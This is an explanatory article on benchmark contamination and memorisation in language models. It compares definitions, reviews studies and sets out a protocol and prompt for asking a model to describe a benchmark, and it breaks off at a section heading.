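# Asking a language model to describe a benchmark: what the answer shows about memorisation

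## What it means for a model to know a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. An item is one task together with its reference answer or the hidden tests that check a solution. Language models learn to predict how a text continues by training on large amounts of text. The benchmark items they are given are mostly written questions and programming problems. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers treat them as measurements of its ability.

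A score measures ability only if the test was new to the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92 per cent on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. An examiner who sees only the scores cannot tell the students apart. Schools handle this problem by locking up the exam paper, but many benchmarks are public files on the web, and language models learn mainly from web text.

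An outsider could find out whether a benchmark was in a model's training data by searching that data, but few developers publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on openness, and the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. New laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the early summaries are vague. OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users, which is not enough to tell whether a particular test file was included.

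The remaining option is to question the model itself, and researchers have published prompts for this since 2023. In a description probe, the researcher gives the model the name or title of a benchmark, shows it none of the items, and asks it to describe the tasks. The researcher treats an accurate answer as a sign that the benchmark appeared in the model's training data, and a poor answer as a sign that it did not. Both conclusions rely on a loose use of the word "know". A person may know a novel only from a review, or well enough to recite its first chapter. A model's knowledge of a benchmark varies at least as much, and some kinds of knowledge raise its score while others hardly affect it.

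### How a test gets into the training data

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train the model further on worked examples of instructions and answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, add that test questions can also enter the training data after release, because companies retrain their products on what users type and some researchers paste in test questions.

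The training cut-off is the date at which the collection of training text ends. A benchmark published after that date is usually new to the model, but the model may have seen its material if the developer retrained it on users' queries. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) describes a dataset called FOMC that came out after OpenAI had collected the data for its GPT-3 models. Later models in the series still did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested their material on GPT-3 models before publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those queries to update the models.

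Many datasets are divided into splits. Researchers train a model on the training split, tune it on a development split and keep the test split for the final score. Sainz and colleagues regard an experiment as completely invalid if the model has trained on the test split with its answers. If only the training split leaked, a comparison with other models developed on that split is still fair, but the result no longer counts as "zero-shot", which requires that the model has seen no examples of the task. OpenAI, for example, deliberately included parts of the training splits of GSM8K and of MATH, another mathematics benchmark, in GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning.

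### Exposure, familiarity and contamination

A model has been exposed to a benchmark if its training data included any text from or about that benchmark. Such text includes the test file, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a leaderboard, or a blog post criticising the wording of a question. Exposure alone does not show what the model retained.

Familiarity with a benchmark means knowing its purpose, its format and the kinds of task it contains. A model can learn all of this from papers and web pages, so it may be thoroughly familiar with a benchmark without having trained on any of the test items.

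Contamination is the presence of the test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. It is a much narrower property of the data than exposure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *INFINI-GRAM MINI* by indexing 46 terabytes of web text and searching for the test questions of 24 benchmarks. They called a question dirty if at least 80 per cent of its overlapping 50-character stretches appeared anywhere in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus for pre-training, 27.7 per cent of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were dirty, while the figure for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was zero.

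A dirty question sometimes appears without its answer. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6 per cent of the dirty items appeared with question and answer just as in the benchmark, and 10.9 per cent appeared without the answer. In a web crawl from early 2025, the share without an answer was 30.2 per cent. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) show how much this matters with a small experiment in *LogProber*. They trained copies of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on a handful of short reasoning puzzles in three ways. Training on question and answer together made the questions highly predictable to the model and its answers accurate. Training on the question text alone made the questions just as predictable but did not improve accuracy. Training on the answers alone produced high accuracy, although the model still assigned low probability to the wording of the questions, so a model can memorise an answer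 without memorising the question.

Even careful developers miss contamination. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, filtered that data for test items before training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still found at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for a later training stage. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training texts that restate a test problem or give the method for solving it. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the confirmed duplicates.

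Other writers divide these categories differently, so the meaning of a report that a model "is contaminated" depends on the definition used. Sainz and colleagues speak of guideline contamination when a model has seen the instructions that told human annotators how to label a dataset, which is exposure and perhaps familiarity under the definitions above. In *DCR* (2025), the loosest of four levels of contamination covers any training text close in meaning to a benchmark item. Its example pairs a benchmark sentence stating that Donald Trump is the 47th US president with a training text stating that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. Under a definition this broad, almost any test of factual knowledge is contaminated once a model has learned the facts, and the word no longer distinguishes an invalid test from one the model passes because it learned the subject.

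Li and Flanigan distinguish test data contamination, where the pre-training data contains the test examples and their labels, from task contamination, where it contains training examples for the same task. Task contamination can therefore occur even if the model has never been trained on the test questions. Li and Flanigan compared 12 models from the GPT-3 period on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. The models beat a trivial baseline (always giving the most common label) far more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan interpret this as a strong sign of task contamination, though they concede that a comparison by date also picks up other causes of improvement.

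### Two definitions of memorisation

A model has memorised particular items when it retains them closely enough to reproduce them or their answers. Researchers have defined this precisely in two main ways, and the same text can count as memorised under one definition but not the other.

The first depends on what a prompt can make the model output. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces *s* when given only *p*, a string of *k* tokens that comes directly before *s* in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means that it outputs its most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Sainz and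 colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks. Their method is to give the model consecutive examples from the dataset file, check whether it produces the next one, and report the share of examples for which it does.

Whether a model reproduces memorised text depends on the prompt. Some researchers call text "discoverable" if a model continues it correctly when given its true beginning, and "extractable" if some prompt, of whatever kind, can elicit it. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) traces this distinction to work from 2023. A description probe gives the model only the benchmark's title, not the beginning of any item, so a model that would complete half the test file from the opening words of each question may still produce nothing useful in response.

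A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It succeeded 7.54 per cent of the time for passages in its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages that were not in the data, because some continuations are easy to predict. They conclude that a claim of memorisation needs a matched comparison showing that the model produces the training text with a probability that would be too high for similar text it cannot have seen. Memorisation is harder to establish for benchmark answers, since many are a single letter or number. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a training item that asks for the value of 2 to the power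 of 100, where a model that answers correctly may have stored the item or done the arithmetic.

The other definition deals with this directly, by comparing the model with a version of itself that never had the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training example *x* as

$$
\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\;x\in S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\subset D,\;x\notin S'}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]
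$$

Here *D* is the full training set, *S* and *S'* are random subsets of it, *A* is the training procedure, and *M* measures how well the resulting model does on *x*. Zhang and colleagues took *M* to be the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. The first term is the average performance of models trained on *x*, and the second is the average performance of models that were not. Both groups learn from the same kind of data, so whatever a model would learn about *x* from the other data cancels out, as *TRAP* (2026) explains, and this includes general skill at the task. In the power-of-two example, the difference would be near zero for a model that can calculate.

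*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) shows that extractability estimates counterfactual memorisation if the model could not have produced the string without training on it. That is a fair assumption for a long and complicated string, but not for an answer like "B", which a model could guess.

The counterfactual definition is expensive to apply. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and nobody will do that with a commercial model. The measure also gives low scores to text that has many near-copies, which is a particular problem for benchmarks. In their results, an odd text in capital letters scored about 0.65, while a stock-market notice from a template that recurs across the dataset scored under 0.04, because leaving out one copy of a text does little when near-copies remain. A famous test question repeated on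 a hundred websites would therefore score low, even if the model could recite it. Anyone applying the measure to a benchmark has to remove all copies of an item together.

Both definitions concern particular strings, so neither covers the kind of summary that a description probe elicits. A model can describe GSM8K as containing arithmetic stories without having retained any of them.

### Understanding as something testable

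A narrow definition of understanding is enough for interpreting a benchmark score, even though philosophers disagree about what understanding is. In this narrow sense, a model understands an item to the extent that changing the item doesn't reduce its performance. The changes must keep the required skill the same while making a remembered answer useless. For example, a problem about Anna's 12 apples could become one about Tomás's 17 tickets, with a different number as the correct answer.

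Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point out that finding a question on the web does not prove that a model memorised it. But if the model relies on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes and the knowledge required stays the same. Angulo and colleagues describe how to test this without misleading oneself. The evaluator chooses the kinds of change before scoring anything (new names, new numbers, an added irrelevant clause), then reports scores on the original and altered items with their margins of error. A gap outside those margins is evidence of a problem, but not proof.

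Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because changes to an item can be small or large. A model may still solve an item when the names are changed but fail when the numbers are. A model can also both remember an item and understand it, just as many people can recite the proof that there are infinitely many primes and also explain it, adapt it or spot a mistake in it. Showing that a model remembers an item therefore does not show that it would fail without the memory.

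*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between three abilities: near-exact recall; "comprehension", the ability to complete familiar patterns even when they are paraphrased; and "reasoning", a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. By the test of altered items, comprehension in this sense already counts as a modest degree of understanding. But it may not be the ability that a benchmark's makers meant to measure, a concern that becomes serious when a model has practised the same kind of exercise thousands of times.

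### Four cases

Four imaginary models, alike except for one ingredient of their training data, show how far these notions can come apart.

| What the training data held | Test items in the data? | Likely description from the name alone | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the paper about the benchmark | None, except quoted examples | Good | Small |
| The test file, with the benchmark's name removed | Yes | Poor | Large, if the model retained the answers |
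| The test items in translation | Yes, as close variants | Poor, unless the name came with them | Possibly large |
| Thousands of similar exercises | No | Poor | Possibly large |

A model whose training data held only the paper has exposure and familiarity, and it can describe the benchmark as well as the paper does. Its advantage on the test is slight, though perhaps not zero. Sainz and colleagues note that detailed annotation guidelines contain examples and help a model that has seen them. Papers also quote test items. Xu and colleagues found four of GPQA's 448 questions (0.89 per cent) in a web crawl from January 2025, and they list blogs and papers that cite a question as an example among the sources of such matches. A model that has seen only the paper might therefore recite a test item word for word without having seen the rest.

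In the opposite case, a model has been trained on the test file without the benchmark's name. Contamination is complete, the model may have memorised much of the file, and its score may be worthless. But the model has no link from the benchmark's name to its content, so a prompt that gives only the name cannot elicit it. Test items do often circulate without the benchmark's name. The questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, were on the web as contest problems, and Xu and colleagues traced contamination of GSM8K to other benchmarks and online quizzes that had borrowed from it.

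Translating a benchmark item changes its words but keeps its content. Angulo and colleagues class translated items as direct contamination because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the leak. This is sensible, since a numerical answer is the same in French, but tests that look for exact wording will tend to miss such contamination. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, testing models on translations of problems they had apparently seen in the original. They collected mathematics problems that each model could complete word for word from a partial statement, translated them into French and repeated the completion test. The detection rate on the originals was 100 per cent by construction. On the translations it fell to 12.2 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 3.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure was slightly below the test's false positive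 rate on translated problems that the model could not have seen. Scores can still rise without verbatim overlap. He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training on paraphrased MMLU items raised Llama 2's score from around 50 per cent to nearly 89 per cent.

The model that has seen thousands of similar exercises is the hardest to classify. It has seen no test items, so it has not memorised any, and it cannot describe the benchmark unless the exercises came with the benchmark's name. Nwadike and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need multi-step reasoning to answer a fourth question, while the second may answer its 10,001st from "muscle memory".

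Experimental evidence supports this worry. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on texts that were close to MuSR items by a numerical measure of similarity, but were not duplicates, barely changed the score. Performance on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, did not improve either. They call the result shallow generalisation because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks. The TrueDetective result is weak evidence for that limit, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on it and the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The rise on the unseen half is well supported, and it shows that practice on the format can raise a score substantially without contamination of the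 items concerned. An altered version of a benchmark that changes only names and numbers may not expose this effect.

None of the four cases combines a good description with a badly inflated score. But the cases separate kinds of text that real training data usually mixes. A well-known benchmark's paper, test file and imitations tend to be on the web together, so a model trained on one has probably been trained on the others. The description probe is appealing because of this correlation, but the correlation is imperfect, and it will be weakest for obscure benchmarks and for those whose makers published the paper and withheld the test.

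### From a description to a verdict on the score

A researcher who concludes from a good description that a benchmark score is unreliable moves through four statements:

1. The model's description is better than a guess.
2. So the training data contained text about the benchmark.
3. So the training data contained the items, and the model retained them.
4. So the score is inflated.

A model's description of a benchmark needs to be compared with what the model could guess. The name GSM8K is short for "grade school math" and the benchmark's roughly 8,000 problems, so a model that can expand the abbreviation can produce a passable description from general knowledge. A benchmark that the model cannot have seen would provide a baseline for guessing, like the matched texts of Cooper and colleagues. If the description of GSM8K is more accurate than that baseline, it is fairly safe to infer exposure,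 because guessing would not explain the additional correct details.

A model that has seen only the benchmark's paper can describe the benchmark, so a description doesn't show that the model retained the items. Saying that it retained them also makes two claims, that the items were in the training data and that the model memorised them, and a description is only indirect evidence for either.

Retaining benchmark items does not necessarily inflate a model's score either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, describes a search of the training data for overlap with the benchmarks and compares scores on all items with scores on the apparently clean ones. It reports that a quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged, but that performance in most cases changed only negligibly. The paper leaves open whether the search flagged too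 much or contamination had little effect. More generally, a model gains nothing from remembering an item it would have solved anyway, which matters most when interpreting the scores of strong models.

A poor description does not show that a model never trained on the benchmark or that its score is clean, though researchers also draw this inference. A model trained on the nameless test file may describe the benchmark poorly even though its score is contaminated. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about extracting text. They state that failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was absent from the training data, since models do not memorise everything they train on and no procedure retrieves everything they memorise.

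A weaker version of the reverse inference makes a claim only about the score, not about the training data. Sainz and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that trained on a benchmark but memorised none of it has no advantage over a model that never saw it, so the leak would be harmless. They call this speculation. The MuSR result counts against it, at least when the data contains many items of one kind, because the score rose on questions the model had no opportunity to memorise.

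## How to ask a model to describe a benchmark

The description probe developed from a simpler request, asking a model to recite the test data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, tried this on ChatGPT about six months after its release. They used the same template to ask ChatGPT to "generate the first instances" of each dataset, filling in the dataset's name, split and format. They then compared the output with the real file.

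The clearest result came from CoNLL-03, a 2003 dataset for finding names in news text and labelling each one as a person, an organisation, a place or "miscellaneous". Its training split opens with a headline in which the EU rejects a German call to boycott British lamb, followed by the reporter's name, the place and the date. ChatGPT reproduced this opening with every label correct. It also produced examples from the development and test splits, including the annotators' mistakes, such as China labelled as a person. The mistakes are the most convincing evidence of memorisation, because a model that worked out the labels for itself would be unlikely to make them.

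A model that gives a correct first example may not have memorised the rest of the file. Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the text collection used to train the open model BLOOM, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-03 with its annotations. A model trained on ROOTS could therefore answer a request for the "first instances" with a perfect example without having seen any others. Anyone using this prompt should also ask for examples from later in the file.

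For ACE05, another dataset for extracting information from text, ChatGPT produced an example with the right format and plausible document identifiers, but the example did not exist in the dataset. Sainz and colleagues treat this as a weaker degree of memorisation that still shows the model saw the dataset in training. That conclusion is too strong. The output is evidence only of familiarity with the dataset, because ChatGPT could have learned the format from documentation or from code that reads the dataset.

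Sainz and colleagues sorted their results under three labels:

- **Contaminated:** the model generates real examples, both text and labels.
- **Suspicious:** the model generates characteristic attributes of the dataset, such as its format or identifiers, but no real examples.
- **Clean:** nothing in the output reflects the original dataset.

Sainz and colleagues used "n/a" for splits that are not public. The description probe essentially collects evidence of the "suspicious" kind. "Clean" is an unfortunate word for the last category, because it describes the output of a prompt but sounds like a finding about the training data. Sainz and colleagues later collected results from other researchers in a public register, the *LM Contamination Index* (2023). They acknowledge that the register is incomplete and ask researchers to run their own small contamination experiment regardless of what it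 lists.

Li and Flanigan adapted the request to look for task contamination. They asked models to generate training examples for 16 datasets. The output did not have to match real examples, because any example of the task can cause task contamination. The original GPT-3 produced examples for none of them, and four later models in the series produced examples for 3, 7, 13 and 13 datasets.

Li and Flanigan interpret this as evidence of task contamination, but the numbers would also rise if later models were better at inventing examples on request. The prompts made invention easy. SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. Its prompt does not name the dataset and asks for sentiment analysis training examples with positive and negative labels, which any competent model can write. The BoolQ prompt describes the dataset as containing a passage, a question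 and a yes-or-no label. Only one prompt gives the dataset's name without a description, and that name, "Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus", indicates the task.

The failures are no easier to interpret. Half of the 12 models, including the original GPT-3, had no instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses), so they could not follow a request to generate anything. Li and Flanigan call the test inconclusive for these models. The test also missed contamination in Alpaca, which could follow instructions. Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained eight examples of the SST-2 task and four of NewsMet, a dataset of metaphors in headlines, but the prompts elicited none of them.

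A base model, trained only to continue text, needs a different kind of prompt, such as the opening of a document for it to complete. Researchers now test base models for leaked items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a test on four models and 20 benchmarks. The test has three levels of match, and the loosest requires the model to reproduce only the question. The paper warns that a result of zero does not establish that the training data was uncontaminated.

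### The Liar's Bar and Cleanup probe

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) give an example of a full description probe in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They had language models play two games and, to find out whether the models might be drawing on memories of them, asked all 12 models to describe both. The probe works as it does for a benchmark, with a game's rules in place of the benchmark's tasks, although neither game is a set of questions with an answer file.

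In the study's version of Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one loaded chamber. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes Cleanup, a game from research on cooperation between artificial agents. Seven players earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, and they can "zap" one another with a beam that temporarily removes the target from play.

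The Liar's Bar prompt asked whether the model knew a game of that name and, if so, to describe seven things in detail:

1. the composition of the deck
2. the number of cards each player receives
3. whether each round has a target card, and how the game chooses it
4. the actions open to a player
5. how challenges work
6. how players are eliminated
7. the optimal strategy

The Cleanup prompt covered five points: the structure of the environment, the full set of actions, the source of rewards, the effect of the "zap" action (including how many timesteps it disables a target) and the cooperative or optimal strategy. Both prompts ended with an instruction to state any uncertainty and not to make up rules.

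All eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reported no familiarity with either game. The four models that Zeng and Rudzicz accessed through the developers' APIs gave more varied answers.

| Model | Liar's Bar | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Described a different game, with 30 drink cards in five colours | Described the standard version, but said that zapping the river cleans it |
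| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Reported no familiarity | Described the standard version, with a zap lasting 25 timesteps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reported no familiarity | Described the standard version, with a zap lasting 25 timesteps |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Expressed uncertainty about the rules | Described the standard version, and suggested a zap of 25 to 50 timesteps without committing to a figure |

The zap lasts 50 steps in the 2021 description of Cleanup, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) gives the same figure. Zeng and Rudzicz shortened it to five because language models take so long over each step. The answer of 25 is wrong for both versions, although DeepSeek-R1 put its confidence at about 90 per cent. Two models gave this same wrong number, so agreement between models does not confirm an answer. Both may have learned the number from text about a similar environment.

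Zeng and Rudzicz redesigned Liar's Bar, with a fixed deck of 28 cards and fixed hands of five, and turned Cleanup from a game of images into one of text. They emphasise that no model reproduced their specific setup, but a model could have done so only by luck or if the new versions had leaked. The probe was more informative about the original Cleanup, which all four API models could describe in outline. Much of what a player needs to know, including the need to keep the river clean, also applies to the text version. A researcher should therefore decide before running a probe whether the question is about the original or the altered version, and keep a separate list of correct answers for each.

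Release dates also affect how to read the results. The video game Liar's Bar went on sale in early access on 2 October 2024, according to Game World Observer's *Liar's Bar peaks at over 100k CCU on Steam* (2024). Qwen2.5-72B, one of the open-weight models, had come out on 19 September, as Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* records, and none of the other seven is newer. Their training data could at most have included advance publicity for the game, so "no familiarity" was the right answer. The same eight models also gave that answer for Cleanup, which had been in published papers for years. They may have lacked the knowledge, or the prompt may have kept them from showing it by discouraging guesses.

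Zeng and Rudzicz give a representative quotation for each of the four API models but do not say how many times they repeated the probe. In their main experiments, they put each basic offer to every model at least 100 times. They also do not report asking about an invented game, which would have shown how readily each model makes up rules. The probe is adequate as a side check in a study about something else, but a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about training data from a description needs a more careful design.

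### Choosing the cue

The cue is the information that identifies the benchmark. It must be specific enough for the model to recognise the right one, but should otherwise reveal as little as possible. These aims conflict, so no cue fully achieves both.

Prompts usually identify a benchmark by name, but some names reveal more than others. "COPA" reveals almost nothing, while "Choice of Plausible Alternatives" reveals that the test-taker chooses between options. Names can also be ambiguous. GPT-4.1 attributed its version of Liar's Bar to a publisher of tabletop games, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the question was about a video game from 2024. "Cleanup" is an ordinary English word, which is presumably why Zeng and Rudzicz added that the environment appears in research on multi-agent reinforcement learning and in DeepMind's Melting Pot suite. This identifies the game, but it also reveals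 that several agents interact and learn from rewards. A year and an author's name would also identify the game, and would reveal less about its content.

The title of the paper that introduced a benchmark is often worse in this respect. The StrategyQA paper is titled "Did Aristotle Use a Laptop? A Question Answering Benchmark with Implicit Reasoning Strategies", from which a model can infer the format, the skill under test and the style of the questions. But the title of the GSM8K paper, "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", omits the benchmark's name, so a model that learned about GSM8K from leaderboards may not connect the title with the benchmark. An audit of the benchmark FrontierOR, covered in a later section, used titles alone. A researcher who tries both the name and the title should keep the results separate, because success with only one suggests which association the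 model has learned.

Naming a split matters more when you ask a model to recite items than when you ask it to describe the benchmark. The training and test splits usually have the same format, so a good description of one fits the other. Sainz and colleagues named the split to find out which part of the dataset the model could reproduce.

The identifier of a single task reveals even less than most benchmark names. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each requiring a fix for a real problem in open-source software. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the benchmark's name and a task identifier that showed only the software project and a number. The model responded with details of the task description and the official fix, including the line numbers. This tests item recall rather than description,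 but it illustrates that a correct answer reveals more about the model's memory when the question contains less information.

### Wording the question

An open question, such as "What do you know about this benchmark?", doesn't suggest any details, so correct details in the answer are persuasive evidence that the model has learned about the benchmark. Omissions are harder to interpret. If the answer leaves out how many options each question has, the model may not have learned that detail, or the detail may have been too minor to include.

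Itemised questions solve that problem and make answers easier to compare across models, but every item discloses something about the benchmark. The Liar's Bar prompt mentions a deck, challenges and elimination, which is enough to guess that the game is a card game about bluffing. GPT-4.1 could have based its description, a "bluffing & deduction party game", on the prompt alone. The Cleanup prompt goes further by naming the zap action and stating that it disables a target for some number of timesteps. A model that answers that zapping disables other agents is therefore repeating the prompt. The same answer would have been evidence of knowledge if the prompt had only asked for a list of every action and its effect.

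It is best to ask the open question first and put the itemised questions in a separate conversation. The itemised questions should make sense for any benchmark, such as what the test-taker receives and how scoring works. If a more specific question is unavoidable, the researcher can check how much it reveals by removing the benchmark's name and asking the model to guess the answer. Details that the model gets right without the name should not count as evidence of memorisation. Foils, which the next section explains, serve a related purpose.

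Hints are acceptable when the researcher counts only what the model adds to them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task identifier and part of a problem description, about software that should not query its database when the username is missing. A model could work out the general fix from that hint. But GPT-5.2 also named the class and method and added a condition about a missing password, which was in the official fix but not in the hint. OpenAI used another model to check that the questioner had not leaked too much in cases like this.

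How to interpret a refusal depends partly on whether the prompt permits the model to say "I don't know". A model without that permission may invent a benchmark, while one strongly warned against fabrication may withhold something it has partly memorised. When Gemini-2.5-Flash refused to describe Liar's Bar, it wrote that it could not do so without inventing information, "which I am explicitly instructed not to do". OpenAI instead asked GPT-5.2 for its "best guess" in a "memory game". In other tests, OpenAI used a prefill, writing the beginning of the model's answer ("Let me be precise about the wording") to make a refusal less natural. A later section reports measurements of how much such instructions matter. A probe should include both a wording that permits the model to decline and one that asks for a best guess, with the results reported separately.

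Both of Zeng and Rudzicz's prompts open with "Do you know...? If yes, please describe", which has a similar effect. A model that answers no can stop there, leaving the researcher with only its report about its own knowledge. A direct request for a description, with permission to decline, gives the model more opportunity to produce what it has learned.

Using several wordings also guards against mistaking an effect of phrasing for a gap in knowledge. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for finding the limits of what models know, warns that a single prompt cannot separate stored knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. It fixes a standard prompt in advance, so that models remain comparable, and then tries a compact version, a version with many formatting marks and a version that forces an answer. Fixing the standard prompt in advance also matters because a researcher who tries ten prompts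 and reports only the best result has given the model ten chances to guess.

### Running the probe

Search tools must be off, because many chat products look things up on the web, and a model that finds the benchmark's paper can describe the benchmark accurately whatever was in its training data. Telling the model to answer from memory is not a reliable substitute for removing the tool. For the same reason, the chat should contain no uploaded files, and features that carry information over from previous chats must be off. These settings are usually easier to control and record through an API than in a consumer app.

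Every attempt needs a new conversation because a model sees its earlier answers when it writes the next one. It may repeat an invented detail and appear consistent, or drop a correct detail because the researcher seemed doubtful. Questions about one benchmark can also reveal facts about another. A researcher who tests both description and item recall should never show items before asking for a description in the same conversation.

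OpenAI's procedure was more persistent. It gave GPT-5 the full details of a task and up to 15 turns to draw information from the target model, and GPT-5 could adapt its strategy to earlier responses. This is a good way to find out whether a model can reproduce something at all, but a poor way to measure how much it recalls from a name, because the questioner knows the answers and may reveal them bit by bit. Researchers can use an adaptive search after the fixed probe, but should not add its successes to the fixed probe's results.

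Repeated samples are necessary because models usually choose each token with some randomness. If a model includes a correct detail with probability *p* in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. A detail that appears in one answer out of five therefore has about an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten answers. More samples also give more chances for a lucky guess, so the useful figure is the share of answers that contain the detail. Setting the randomness to zero makes results easier to repeat, but it shows only one of the answers a model might give.

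The length limit on answers is easy to overlook. Zeng and Rudzicz list a maximum of 256 tokens (roughly 190 English words) for the Llama and Qwen models, while the API models had 1,024. The lower limit cannot explain why the Llama and Qwen models denied knowing the games, though it leaves very little room for a description with seven parts and would have cut short any detailed answer they tried to give.

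### A model protocol

This procedure suits a benchmark with a published description and a chat model available through an API. The numbers are reasonable defaults, not established standards.

1. Write down the correct answers before querying the model, using the benchmark's own paper. Record the version of the benchmark, its publication date and the model's training cut-off. Mark any fact that a reader could guess from the name or from the questions.
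2. Choose a cue. Start with the benchmark's usual name, and add an author and a year if the name is ambiguous. Treat the paper's title as a separate condition.
3. Write a standard prompt with an open question and permission to decline. Prepare one variant that paraphrases it, one that asks for a best guess and one with itemised questions. Don't change any of them after seeing answers.
4. Turn off search, file access and memory of previous chats. Record the exact model version, the date, any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the sampling settings. Allow at least 1,000 tokens for the answer, and more if the model's reasoning counts towards the limit.
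5. Run each prompt ten times, with a new conversation for each run. Use the same prompts and settings for the foils, and mix them in random order with the real benchmark.
6. Save every answer, including refusals and answers that break off. Report how many of the ten answers contained each correct detail, and keep the results for each prompt apart.

With four prompts, this comes to 40 answers per model for each cue, which is few enough to repeat when a developer releases a new version. For a base model, the researcher can replace the prompts with an unfinished passage such as "The benchmark NAME, which AUTHOR and colleagues introduced in YEAR, consists of" and collect the continuations. The results are not directly comparable with a chat model's, because a base model has no clear way to decline.

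The standard prompt below covers only features that nearly every benchmark has, so it reveals little about any particular one. It also instructs the model to mark uncertain statements. These marks help distinguish confident errors from hedged ones, but they cannot replace checking the answer, since DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong zap duration confidently.

> Please describe NAME, a benchmark that AUTHOR and colleagues published in YEAR. Answer from memory. Explain what a single task looks like, what the test-taker has to produce and how the scoring works. Include any specific details you remember. Mark any statement you are unsure of. If you do not recognise this benchmark, say so instead of describing it.

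For the best-guess variant, the last sentence becomes "If you do not recognise this benchmark, give your best guess." The itemised variant keeps the rest of the prompt but replaces the request for an explanation with separate questions:

A prompt can ask the model what information the test-taker receives in each task, what form an answer takes, and how answers are checked for correctness. It can also ask where the benchmark's creators got the tasks, how many tasks there are, and how the creators divided them.

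## How to score the description

After running the prompt ten times, a researcher can score the answers by breaking the benchmark into small facts, checking each answer against them, and measuring how often a model that was not trained on the benchmark gets the same facts right. This is better than relying on a general impression of the answers, which is a poor guide to what the model knows. For example, "A challenging benchmark of diverse reasoning problems" sounds informed, but it would fit hundreds of benchmarks.

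*DCR* is the closest published method to this scheme. Its "test sheet" is a set of prompts about a benchmark, and a person marks each reply yes or no according to whether it shows contamination. The score is the share of replies marked yes. This takes little work, but a description contains many claims, and a single yes or no cannot record which are right.

### Writing down the facts

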